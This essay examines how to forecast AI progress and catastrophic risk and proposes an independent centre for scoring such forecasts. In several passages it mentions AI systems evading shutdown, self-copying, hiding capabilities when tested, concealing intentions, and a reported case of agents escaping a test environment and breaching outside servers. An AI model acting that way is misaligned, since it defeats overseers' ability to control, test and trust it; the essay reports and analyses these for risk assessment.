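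The forecasts were about "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A collapse would count only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

For each crux, participants gave its probability and their estimate of the long-term risk for either answer. These numbers have to fit together. If *C* is the crux and *X* the catastrophe,

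P(*X*) = P(*C*) P(*X* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) P(*X* | not *C*).

In the institute's example, a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25%. The crux has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would lower the forecast to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25%, so the participant can't expect the answer to raise or lower the forecast on average.

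Resolving a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic's forecast and a concerned participant's only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. If they agree on its probability, the gap should on average be as wide after the crux is resolved as before.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

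This crux looks weaker in percentage points than in ratios. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If the concerned group stayed at 25%, the ratio between the two groups' estimates would fall from 250 to 25.

A "no" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the models lacked the ability or that they hid it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when people are testing them. The concerned participants of 2023 expected a "no" to reassure them, but it should reassure them less if models are good at recognising tests.

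By the end of the project, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to warnings about AI risk.

The participants were chosen for their unusually strong disagreement, so the 5% figure may not apply to other disputes. Still, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. Most existing forecasting contests measure these, so accurate scores on them would probably do little to resolve the dispute about catastrophe.

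Much of that dispute concerned timing. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to test the sceptics' date.

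Organisers also need a way to choose cruxes before anyone knows the answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes an "evidence ratio". This is the difference between a panel's average risk estimate if the answer is yes and its average if the answer is no, divided by the typical spread of estimates within each case. A question about AI's programming ability should score high, and one about the baseball World Series should score close to zero.

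The ratio does not account for how likely each answer is, so a shocking but nearly impossible event can score highest. The 2023 calculations avoided this problem by weighting each change of mind by its probability.

### Conditional forecasts and the branch that never happens

Officials usually want to know what would reduce a risk. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a serious incident if companies adopt a safeguard and the chance if they don't. The organisers then score the forecast whose condition was met and void the other.

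The difference between the two answers does not measure the safeguard's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates. Governments are more likely to order masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

Suppose that half of all new AI models are dangerous. A safeguard halves the chance of a serious incident, from 40% to 20% for a dangerous model and from 4% to 2% for a safe one. Companies apply it to 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Serious incidents then occur with 16.4% of the models that have the safeguard and 11.2% of those that don't, so even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would make the safeguard look harmful.

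A forecaster who can influence the decision has another reason to mislead. For example, a forecaster might expect an incident with 40% probability if a company uses the safeguard and 95% if it doesn't. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is 0.24 with the safeguard but only 0.0475 without it, because near-certain events are easier to forecast. If the company chooses the option with the lower forecast risk, the forecaster can expect a better score by claiming that an incident is 99% likely with the safeguard. The company then drops the safeguard, and the organisers void the false forecast because its condition was never met.

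Random assignment would solve both problems. A company could randomly choose which of its services get a new safeguard first, as in a drug trial. The two groups of services would then be alike on average, and no forecaster could influence the choice. But nobody can randomly assign a worldwide pause in AI development, because there would be only one.

For such policies, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately while everything else stays the same. Forecasters can then ignore the circumstances that would normally lead governments to adopt it. This is the question officials want answered, but the assumption never comes true, so the forecasts cannot be scored against actual outcomes.

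### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to compare them with. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for closely predicting the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best guess at its median is also their best guess at the truth.

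Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and giving them a prize only if their answers match. The forecasters could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 500 million after careful research. In either case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of the three will always do the research, and that careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

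A test of the method in June 2021 used questions whose answers could be checked. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third for prizes drawn at random. Their median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were therefore about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcomes, though they did slightly worse on a measure that included their full ranges (−0.51 against −0.61).

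The superforecasters were a good target because they were accurate on questions like these, but nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about extinction. Reciprocal scoring among seismologists who accepted the gap hypothesis would have rewarded them for giving high probabilities to the red zones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between groups may reflect a shared misconception.

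The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster who reports *f* gets

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*,

where θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts and *C* is the cost of the effort. The constants α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about being right and about matching the others. The model assumes that people share no information beforehand, and in that case they report their own best estimate.

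If everyone has also seen a published estimate as reliable as their own private information, an honest forecaster would weight the two equally. But in the same model, when π is nine times α, forecasters give their private information a weight of only about 9%, because the published estimate better predicts what others will say. A widely reported estimate, such as 10%, could therefore dominate the results. Large teams that share information would reduce this problem.

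In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This may reflect good judgement, but a simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, which gives anyone whose own estimate is near the median an advantage in guessing it. Karger and colleagues (2025) found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, as we would expect if people make this assumption.

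The XPT will allow a better test because it recorded both people's own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts. For now, reciprocal scores mainly measure how well people understand their colleagues. They will deserve some weight on questions that never resolve if the people who predicted others' forecasts well in 2022 also turn out to be more accurate in 2030.

### Small incidents and large disasters

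Minor AI incidents are far more common than disasters, so forecasts of minor incidents can be scored every year. Similarly, seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. They convert one rate into the other with the Gutenberg–Richter law, which they have checked in many regions using a common magnitude scale.

Even so, the conversion is imprecise. If seismologists extrapolate from the number of magnitude 4 earthquakes, raising *b* from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the expected number of magnitude 7 earthquakes by a factor of four. M8's disputed score depended partly on this kind of conversion.

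No established law relates the frequency of AI incidents to their size, and there isn't even an agreed measure of size. Suppose researchers measured size by deaths and found that the number of incidents with at least *x* deaths was proportional to *x*^(−*a*). If 100 incidents a year killed at least one person, the expected rate of incidents killing at least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, would be one every 283 years with *a* = 0.5 and one every eight million years with *a* = 1. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 28,000, and a record consisting mostly of incidents with a few deaths could not rule out a different exponent for much larger ones.

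A takeover may also have different causes from a minor incident. Small and large earthquakes both come from slipping faults, but a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice has little in common with a system that plans to escape human control. A capable system with such a plan might avoid small incidents because they would alert people. A record with few incidents could therefore mean that AI is safe or that it is hiding its intentions.

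In ETAS, each earthquake makes others more likely for a while. An AI incident may instead make a disaster less likely, if engineers fix the fault or governments tighten the rules, or it may be a sign that worse is coming. Without knowing which effect is stronger, forecasters can't tell whether a rise in incidents should raise or lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend looking for events between the trivial and the almost impossible. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they give it less than one chance in 100,000. A naval skirmish that kills a few people would raise the risk only slightly, but it has a 1% to 10% chance of happening. For AI, a middle case might be a system that evades a shutdown order outside a test and keeps running for several days.

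Organisers could score forecasts of minor AI incidents straight away. But to use these forecasts as evidence about catastrophe, researchers would first have to find a stable relation between minor and serious incidents, then test it prospectively on new generations of AI.

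## Incentives, independence and access to unreleased models

Even when the outcomes become known, a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the highest score on average, and many have other goals. A contestant may care only about finishing first, and an AI company may care more about keeping its next model secret than about its score.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

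*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how prizes distort forecasts. In its example, a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, and a single prize will go to her or to a rival who reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but the prize depends only on whether she beats her rival.

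With more contestants, the reports can stop reflecting what people believe at all. If 50 entrants all think AI has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem this year, and all report that honestly, they tie and each has a 2% chance of the prize. An entrant who reports 9% instead has a 90% chance of winning alone. If the others respond by reporting zero, the best move is to report something higher, which has a 10% chance of winning alone. The organiser could end up with many zeros and a few high numbers from people who all hold the same belief.

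Contestants do think this way. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, runs one each year on American college basketball. Its 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the single best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. Let *Sᵢ* = 1 − (*pᵢ* − *x*)² be a contestant's Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *S̄* be the average score of the other contestants. With *n* contestants, the chance of winning is

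(1/*n*)(1 + *Sᵢ* − *S̄*).

These chances add up to 1. Contestants can't change the others' scores, so the best way to win is to maximize their own expected score, which they do by reporting what they believe. In the first example, the forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports her true belief of 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

The drawback is that the prize depends mostly on luck. With 100 contestants and a $10,000 prize, research that improves someone's score by 0.05, a large improvement, raises their expected winnings by $5.

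Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. But suppose one forecaster correctly says 30% on every question and a rival says 40%. If the organisers compare total Brier scores, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of finishing ahead after about 230 independent questions, whereas with a lottery for each question, reaching the same chance takes about 27,000. This version also guarantees honest forecasts only if knowing the answer to one question wouldn't help contestants predict the others, which is rarely true when one new AI model can settle ten questions at once.

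Exaggeration may do less harm to a crowd's average than to individual forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But better methods of combining forecasts can correct for excessive caution without anyone exaggerating, and a testing centre also needs to know what each forecaster believes.

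### Paying experts to forecast and to update

A flat fee gives experts no reason to lie, but it doesn't reward them for thinking hard. LEAP's maximum of $2,000 a year is roughly $30 a question, which is enough for an expert's attention but not for a day of research. The simplest addition is to pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues say such payments are rare outside experiments, partly because one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to pay out. The extra paperwork seems manageable for a panel of a few hundred people. Paying each of LEAP's first 339 experts up to $1,000 a year this way would cost at most $339,000 a year.

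The organisers should score the forecast that stands on each day, to reward experts for updating. Suppose an expert says 20% on a question that is open for 300 days, and on day 200 she reads news that convinces her the chance is 60%. If she leaves her forecast at 20%, her expected Brier penalty will be (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 higher on each remaining day than if she updates, or about 0.05 higher averaged over the whole period. She would have no reason to update if only her first forecast counted, and she could wait until the answer was nearly known if only her last one did.

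Rewarding forecasters with reputation costs the organisers almost nothing, but forecasters often have to compete for it too. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, gave superforecaster status to its top 2%. Reputation can also discourage updating, since a public figure who moves from 10% to 40% may look inconsistent. Some forecasters update anyway, as Cotra did when she called her month-old forecast of the time horizon much too low. Reputation gives little incentive to company employees who may not publish their forecasts at all.

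Prediction markets reward updating immediately. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so someone with new information can profit by moving the price, which serves as the forecast. In a thin market, one with few traders, the price may be weeks old because nobody expects to earn enough to correct it. The organiser can attract traders by running an automated market that always offers to trade. In a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, moving the price from *p₀* to *p₁* costs

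*b* ln((1 − *p₀*)/(1 − *p₁*)),

where *b* sets the size of the subsidy. With *b* = $1,000, the organiser can lose at most $693 on a market that opens at 50%. But a trader can push the price from 10% to 20% for $118, and would get back $81 on average if the true chance is 10%. Someone who wanted to make an AI disaster look twice as likely could therefore do so for an expected loss of $37, at least until another trader noticed.

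Long horizons are a harder problem. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 14 years is worth about 51 cents today. If an exchange pays no interest, someone who gives an event a 60% chance by 2040 should therefore pay no more than 30 cents for a "yes" contract and no more than 20 cents for a "no" contract. This person has no reason to trade when the "yes" price is between 30 and 80 cents. Paying interest on the stakes would largely solve this, but it wouldn't persuade people to bet on a catastrophe they don't expect to survive.

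Insider trading is another problem. An employee who knows that an unreleased model has passed a threshold can pay 20 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1. The trade makes the price more accurate, so a centre interested only in accuracy might welcome it. But the insider's profit comes from outsiders, who will leave if they expect to lose, making the market thinner. The employee may also be breaking a duty of confidentiality or be able to influence the outcome.

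Paying a panel of experts a fee plus an amount based on each day's score avoids most of these problems. Markets are more useful for questions that resolve soon and attract many traders. The organisers should bar employees from trading on questions about their own company's models.

### What the companies know first

Companies' own forecasts would be valuable because they could draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, the same knowledge that makes insider trading profitable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. An outsider who extrapolated the earlier trend would have expected about half that progress.

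METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

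Companies can also influence the answers. If a company finishes a powerful system in December 2027, it could decide the question about 40-hour tasks by choosing whether to release the system on 31 December or 2 January. It could also train a model for the test that settles a question. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

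OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The funding and access were relevant to anyone forecasting scores on the benchmark, including the people in the AI Digest survey who answered before the announcement, though they don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

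### Sealed forecasts or disclosure to a regulator

A company could record forecasts based on its private knowledge without revealing them to competitors. Before testing a new model, its staff would write down their forecasts of the model's scores and publish a hash of the file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When the company later published the file, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The staff would have to add random text to the file before hashing it, because a rival could otherwise calculate the hash of every likely forecast and look for a match.

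Even with hashes, a company could seal ten different forecasts and open only the best one. To prevent this, the testing centre would have to keep a numbered list of the sealed files and require the company to open every one. It would also need to set a deadline for opening them, perhaps a year after sealing, because companies keep some models for internal use and never release them.

The centre could ask outside forecasters the same questions on the same day. If a company gave the actual result a 90% chance and the outsiders gave it 30%, the company's lead in log score would be ln 3, or about 1.1. Over many questions, the average lead would measure how much the company's private knowledge improved its forecasts. The centre would be wise to offer no prize, though, because a company can make its own forecast come true by stopping training early or holding back a better version.

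A sealed forecast can't warn the public before a model is released. If a company privately believes that its next model has a 30% chance of being able to help someone build a biological weapon, the public gains little from finding out afterwards. A regulator who saw the forecast beforehand could ask for more tests or delay the release. But a company that expects a high forecast to bring restrictions has a reason to report a low one, and the public can't check a forecast that only the regulator has seen.

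Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how public and private versions can differ. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

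The two approaches can be combined. The company would give the regulator the full forecast at once and publish its hash. The centre would open and score the forecast later. Companies that regularly underestimated their models' ordinary test scores would then be easy to spot, even if forecasts of disasters could never be scored.

### What companies have agreed to

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help developers show compliance with the AI Act, comes close to requiring forecasts. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide risks into tiers and estimate when they will first build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The EU's AI Office receives these estimates, but the Code doesn't set up a system for scoring them. The Code also calls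 for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

Company safety frameworks rely more on thresholds than on forecasts, and the company usually decides whether it has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a May review of the previous report, METR had found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse. These disagreements suggest that access did not make METR reluctant to criticise.

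Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies later accepted. By the end of December, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, a board committee meeting are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, none involves a forecast, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

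### The dispute over OpenAI's staff and METR

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing and allowed to talk to them. This became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, with Korbak as the technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation.

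OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

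Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been talking to people outside the company about commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says the complaint against her concerned an executive's email account. She had received access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

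Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. If OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing beforehand on what employees could share, the dispute would have been easier to settle and might not have arisen. Without such rules, even a justified dismissal can make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

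The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR among four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

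The assessors' access is still narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four assessors can read the company's internal chat, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

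Apollo's terms for publication are better. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. METR had a similar right at Anthropic, where it could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. For a forecasting question, a redacted explanation is much less of a problem than a redacted result, because an evaluator can settle the question by publishing one agreed number while the company keeps the rest secret.

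### Who could pay for a neutral centre

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They suggest American research agencies and private philanthropy as funders. But every likely host or funder has some interest in the results.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Money and access to unreleased models | They would be paying for their own scores |
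| A national government | Steady funding and legal powers | It may want forecasts that support its policies |
| Private donors | Independence from companies and governments | They may favour people who share their views on AI risk |
| METR or Epoch AI | Experience of measuring AI | They would score forecasts against their own measurements |
| Forecasting organisations | Experience of running panels and contests | Some sell forecasts or enter their own contests |
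| Commercial auditors | Experience with confidential records | The companies they audit are their customers |
| A university | Academic freedom and a long life | Its researchers may enter forecasts or depend on company grants |

Independence is partly a matter of degree. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free computing credits from the company, mostly to analyse data. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. People who point out conflicts of interest may also have their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a loophole in the White House accord's provisions on independent assessment, but runs a firm that sells such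 assessments. RAND, which published the recommendations by Sarma and colleagues, already does the kind of work they want funders to expand.

The best host for the centre would be a university or a new non-profit with no forecasts of its own in the test. Several funders should commit money for at least five years, and none should supply so much that the centre would have to close if that funder withdrew. AI companies could contribute to a common fund but should have no say in how the centre spends it. METR could still supply the measurements, provided someone else wrote the questions and METR's staff did not submit forecasts on them.

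## Designing a testing centre for AI forecasts

An AI testing centre could copy most of CSEP's rules, but it couldn't expect as many outcomes to test forecasts against. The table compares the two fields and gives the main consequence of each difference.

| Feature | Earthquakes | AI progress | What the centre should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying rate | Hardly changes over decades | Can change within months | Freeze the code but supply new data |
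| Outcomes | Hundreds of small earthquakes | Many results depend on a few companies | Compare entrants by quarter as well as by question |
| Effect of forecasts | None | They can attract money or restrictions | Seal forecasts until the outcomes are known |
| Measurement | One catalogue and one scale | Benchmarks that wear out | Store old tests and rerun them |
| Inside knowledge | Nobody has seen next month's earthquakes | Company staff may have seen the next model | Bar staff from questions about their employer |

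The most important difference is that AI changes much faster than earthquake patterns do. HKJ's map of small earthquakes was fixed by the start of 2006 and was still the best of its group in 2020. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow about elevenfold in two years, and if they double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold. A fixed table of forecasts like RELM's would soon be useless for AI. The next-day test is a better model, because CSEP froze the forecasting programs but gave them new data every day.

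Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to early climate projection and pandemic planning, where the important events are too rare to provide regular feedback. A centre can't remove that problem, but it can provide controlled access, a reproducible way of running forecasts and a long-term archive. According to Iturrieta and colleagues, CSEP's centres were built to ensure these three things.

The following two-year experiment is a proposal. Existing projects have tried many of its parts, but none has combined them. The numbers of questions and the rule for declaring a winner are new.

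### Registering and sealing forecasts

Entrants would send their forecasts to a public registry by noon Universal Time on the first day of each quarter. A single deadline would prevent the problem in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, when METR published a new record three days before the survey closed. The registry would immediately publish each file's submission time and hash, but keep the file sealed until judges had settled the quarter's outcomes. Because the registry would already hold the full file, entrants couldn't withhold a bad forecast later.

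Finance offers a precedent. In November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky published hashes of a file that named 27 suspected price bubbles and gave likely end dates for 25 of them (*The Financial Bubble Experiment*, 2010). They posted the hashes on a public preprint server so that the date would be independently recorded, promised to reveal every forecast, and released the file on 2 May 2011 as planned. They had kept the forecasts secret until then partly to avoid encouraging speculation.

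But they had not settled how to score the forecasts, which left room for generous scoring even though sealing prevented changes to the forecasts themselves. They later gave each one a mark of −1, 0 or 1, which they called "somewhat subjective", and most received the top mark. Most of the 25 assets also had a major correction within three days of the last data used, so the forecasts were far from independent.

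Sealing forecasts also prevents forecasters from copying each other. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who build forecasting bots, describes a tournament in which the bots post their forecasts and reasoning for all participants to read. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) avoids this by having AI systems submit only a hash of their forecasts combined with secret random text, then reveal the forecasts after the deadline.

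The proposed centre would keep forecasts sealed for longer, until the outcomes were final, so that judges could decide the outcomes without knowing who would benefit. Sealing would also prevent the forecasts from affecting events during the quarter. The drawback is that the public would have to wait about four months to see them.

### Three tracks and one freeze

People, statistical models and AI systems would compete in separate tracks but answer the same questions. The people's track would be open to everyone, because expertise does not guarantee accuracy. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

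People could use AI tools, since the centre couldn't enforce a ban. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research by Metaculus and others, cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The track would therefore measure how well people forecast with whatever help they choose.

In the other two tracks, entrants would submit code, and the centre would run it every quarter without their involvement. All programs would receive the same data, and AI systems would also receive the same dated news archive. Metaculus already keeps its own bots unchanged during each season.

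The centre would freeze AI systems for two years, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that a bot's accuracy drifts downward if its developers never update the underlying model. In one test on past events, performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years, and access to news only partly made up for the loss. Developers could therefore enter a new version in any quarter, but it would start with no record, and the centre would keep running the old one. RELM treated Ebel and colleagues' corrected forecasts in much the same way.

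Systems that rely on a company's hosted model would appear in a separate list, because the centre can't freeze a model it doesn't hold.

The main score would use only the forecast registered at the start of the quarter. Otherwise, an entrant could gain an advantage by waiting for more news before forecasting. Entrants could still update their forecasts at any time, and the registry would date each update and keep the earlier forecasts. The daily scores would count towards entrants' pay.

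### Thirty questions a quarter

Each quarter would have ten questions on what AI can do, ten on how widely people use it and ten on incidents. All of them would open on the first day of the quarter and concern the situation on the last day. The quarters wouldn't overlap, because Iturrieta and colleagues describe evaluating forecasts for overlapping periods as an unsolved problem.

In each group, seven questions would repeat the same measures every quarter, building a series from which to calculate trends. The centre would draw the other three by lot from a pool of 20 after the code was frozen, so that neither the question writers nor the entrants could choose the questions that suited them. No more than three of the ten capability questions could depend on any one measuring organisation, because METR supplied almost three quarters of the observations in Costa's audit.

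The centre could borrow adoption questions from LEAP, which has already asked about company valuations, hiring and infrastructure construction. For incidents, it could ask how many serious cases companies will report to a named regulator. That number depends on the reporting rules, so the centre would fix the definition for the whole two years.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has useful rules for writing questions. Each question needs a source that will still exist on the date the question is decided, and it can't be one that people could answer by looking up an existing forecast. The event should also have a probability between 5% and 95%. This range excludes rare disasters, but 240 questions would be too few to show who forecasts those well.

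Where possible, the centre should ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. If forecasts are normal distributions with slightly different centres, detecting the difference takes about 57% more yes-or-no questions than questions about quantities.

Three months is a short time, so the first round would also include ten questions with a two-year deadline. The centre would report these separately, because they would produce only one set of outcomes.

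### What an entrant has to beat

The centre would publish three reference forecasts alongside the questions, so anyone who copied one would only match its score. All three would give probabilities based on the size of past errors.

The "no change" forecast assumes that each measure will stay at its latest value. An entrant that can't beat it has shown no ability to foresee change. The typical individual in the XPT failed to beat it, but on benchmarks it is too easy to beat. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue, and further away only on public concern about technology.

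The trend forecast continues the average growth of the past two years. For example, in April 2026 LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The record was then 1.5 hours, so at one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. People may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they should have to show that those reasons make their forecasts more accurate than the trend forecast. The XPT's median forecasts showed no such advantage.

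The third reference is the previous panel median. Each quarter, panel members would forecast the repeated measures for both the coming quarter and the one after. Three months later, the median of their forecasts for the later quarter would become the reference for new forecasts of that quarter. Beating it would show that an entrant had added something to what the panel already knew. LEAP's repeated questions would allow a similar comparison, but no AI contest requires entrants to beat all three references. The centre would need a rehearsal quarter to produce the first panel median, and could also use that time to check the installed code.

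### Scoring three invented entrants

Suppose a group of people, a statistical model and an AI system answer six questions, with the probabilities of "yes" shown below. The last row gives the average log score, where closer to zero is better.

| Question | No change | Trend | Previous panel | People | Statistical model | AI system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark score reaches 60% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 60% | 80% | Yes |
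| Time horizon grows by half | 15% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 55% | 75% | Yes |
| Share of firms using AI rises two points | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 20% | No |
| AI companies' revenue rises 20% | 25% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 70% | Yes |
| Regulator receives over 40 incident reports | 30% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 10% | No |
| An AI agent escapes a test environment | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 5% | Yes |
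| Average log score | −1.32 | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.70 | |

The AI system had the best forecast on five of the six questions but finished last among the three entrants because it gave only a 5% chance to an event that happened. The people came first, with an average lead of 0.08 over the previous panel, but the 95% interval for that lead would run from −0.07 to 0.23 even if the questions were independent. The centre should therefore declare no winner.

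The people were also lucky. If their probabilities had been exactly right, their expected lead over the previous panel would have been 0.015. The centre would need about 990 independent questions like these to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that small.

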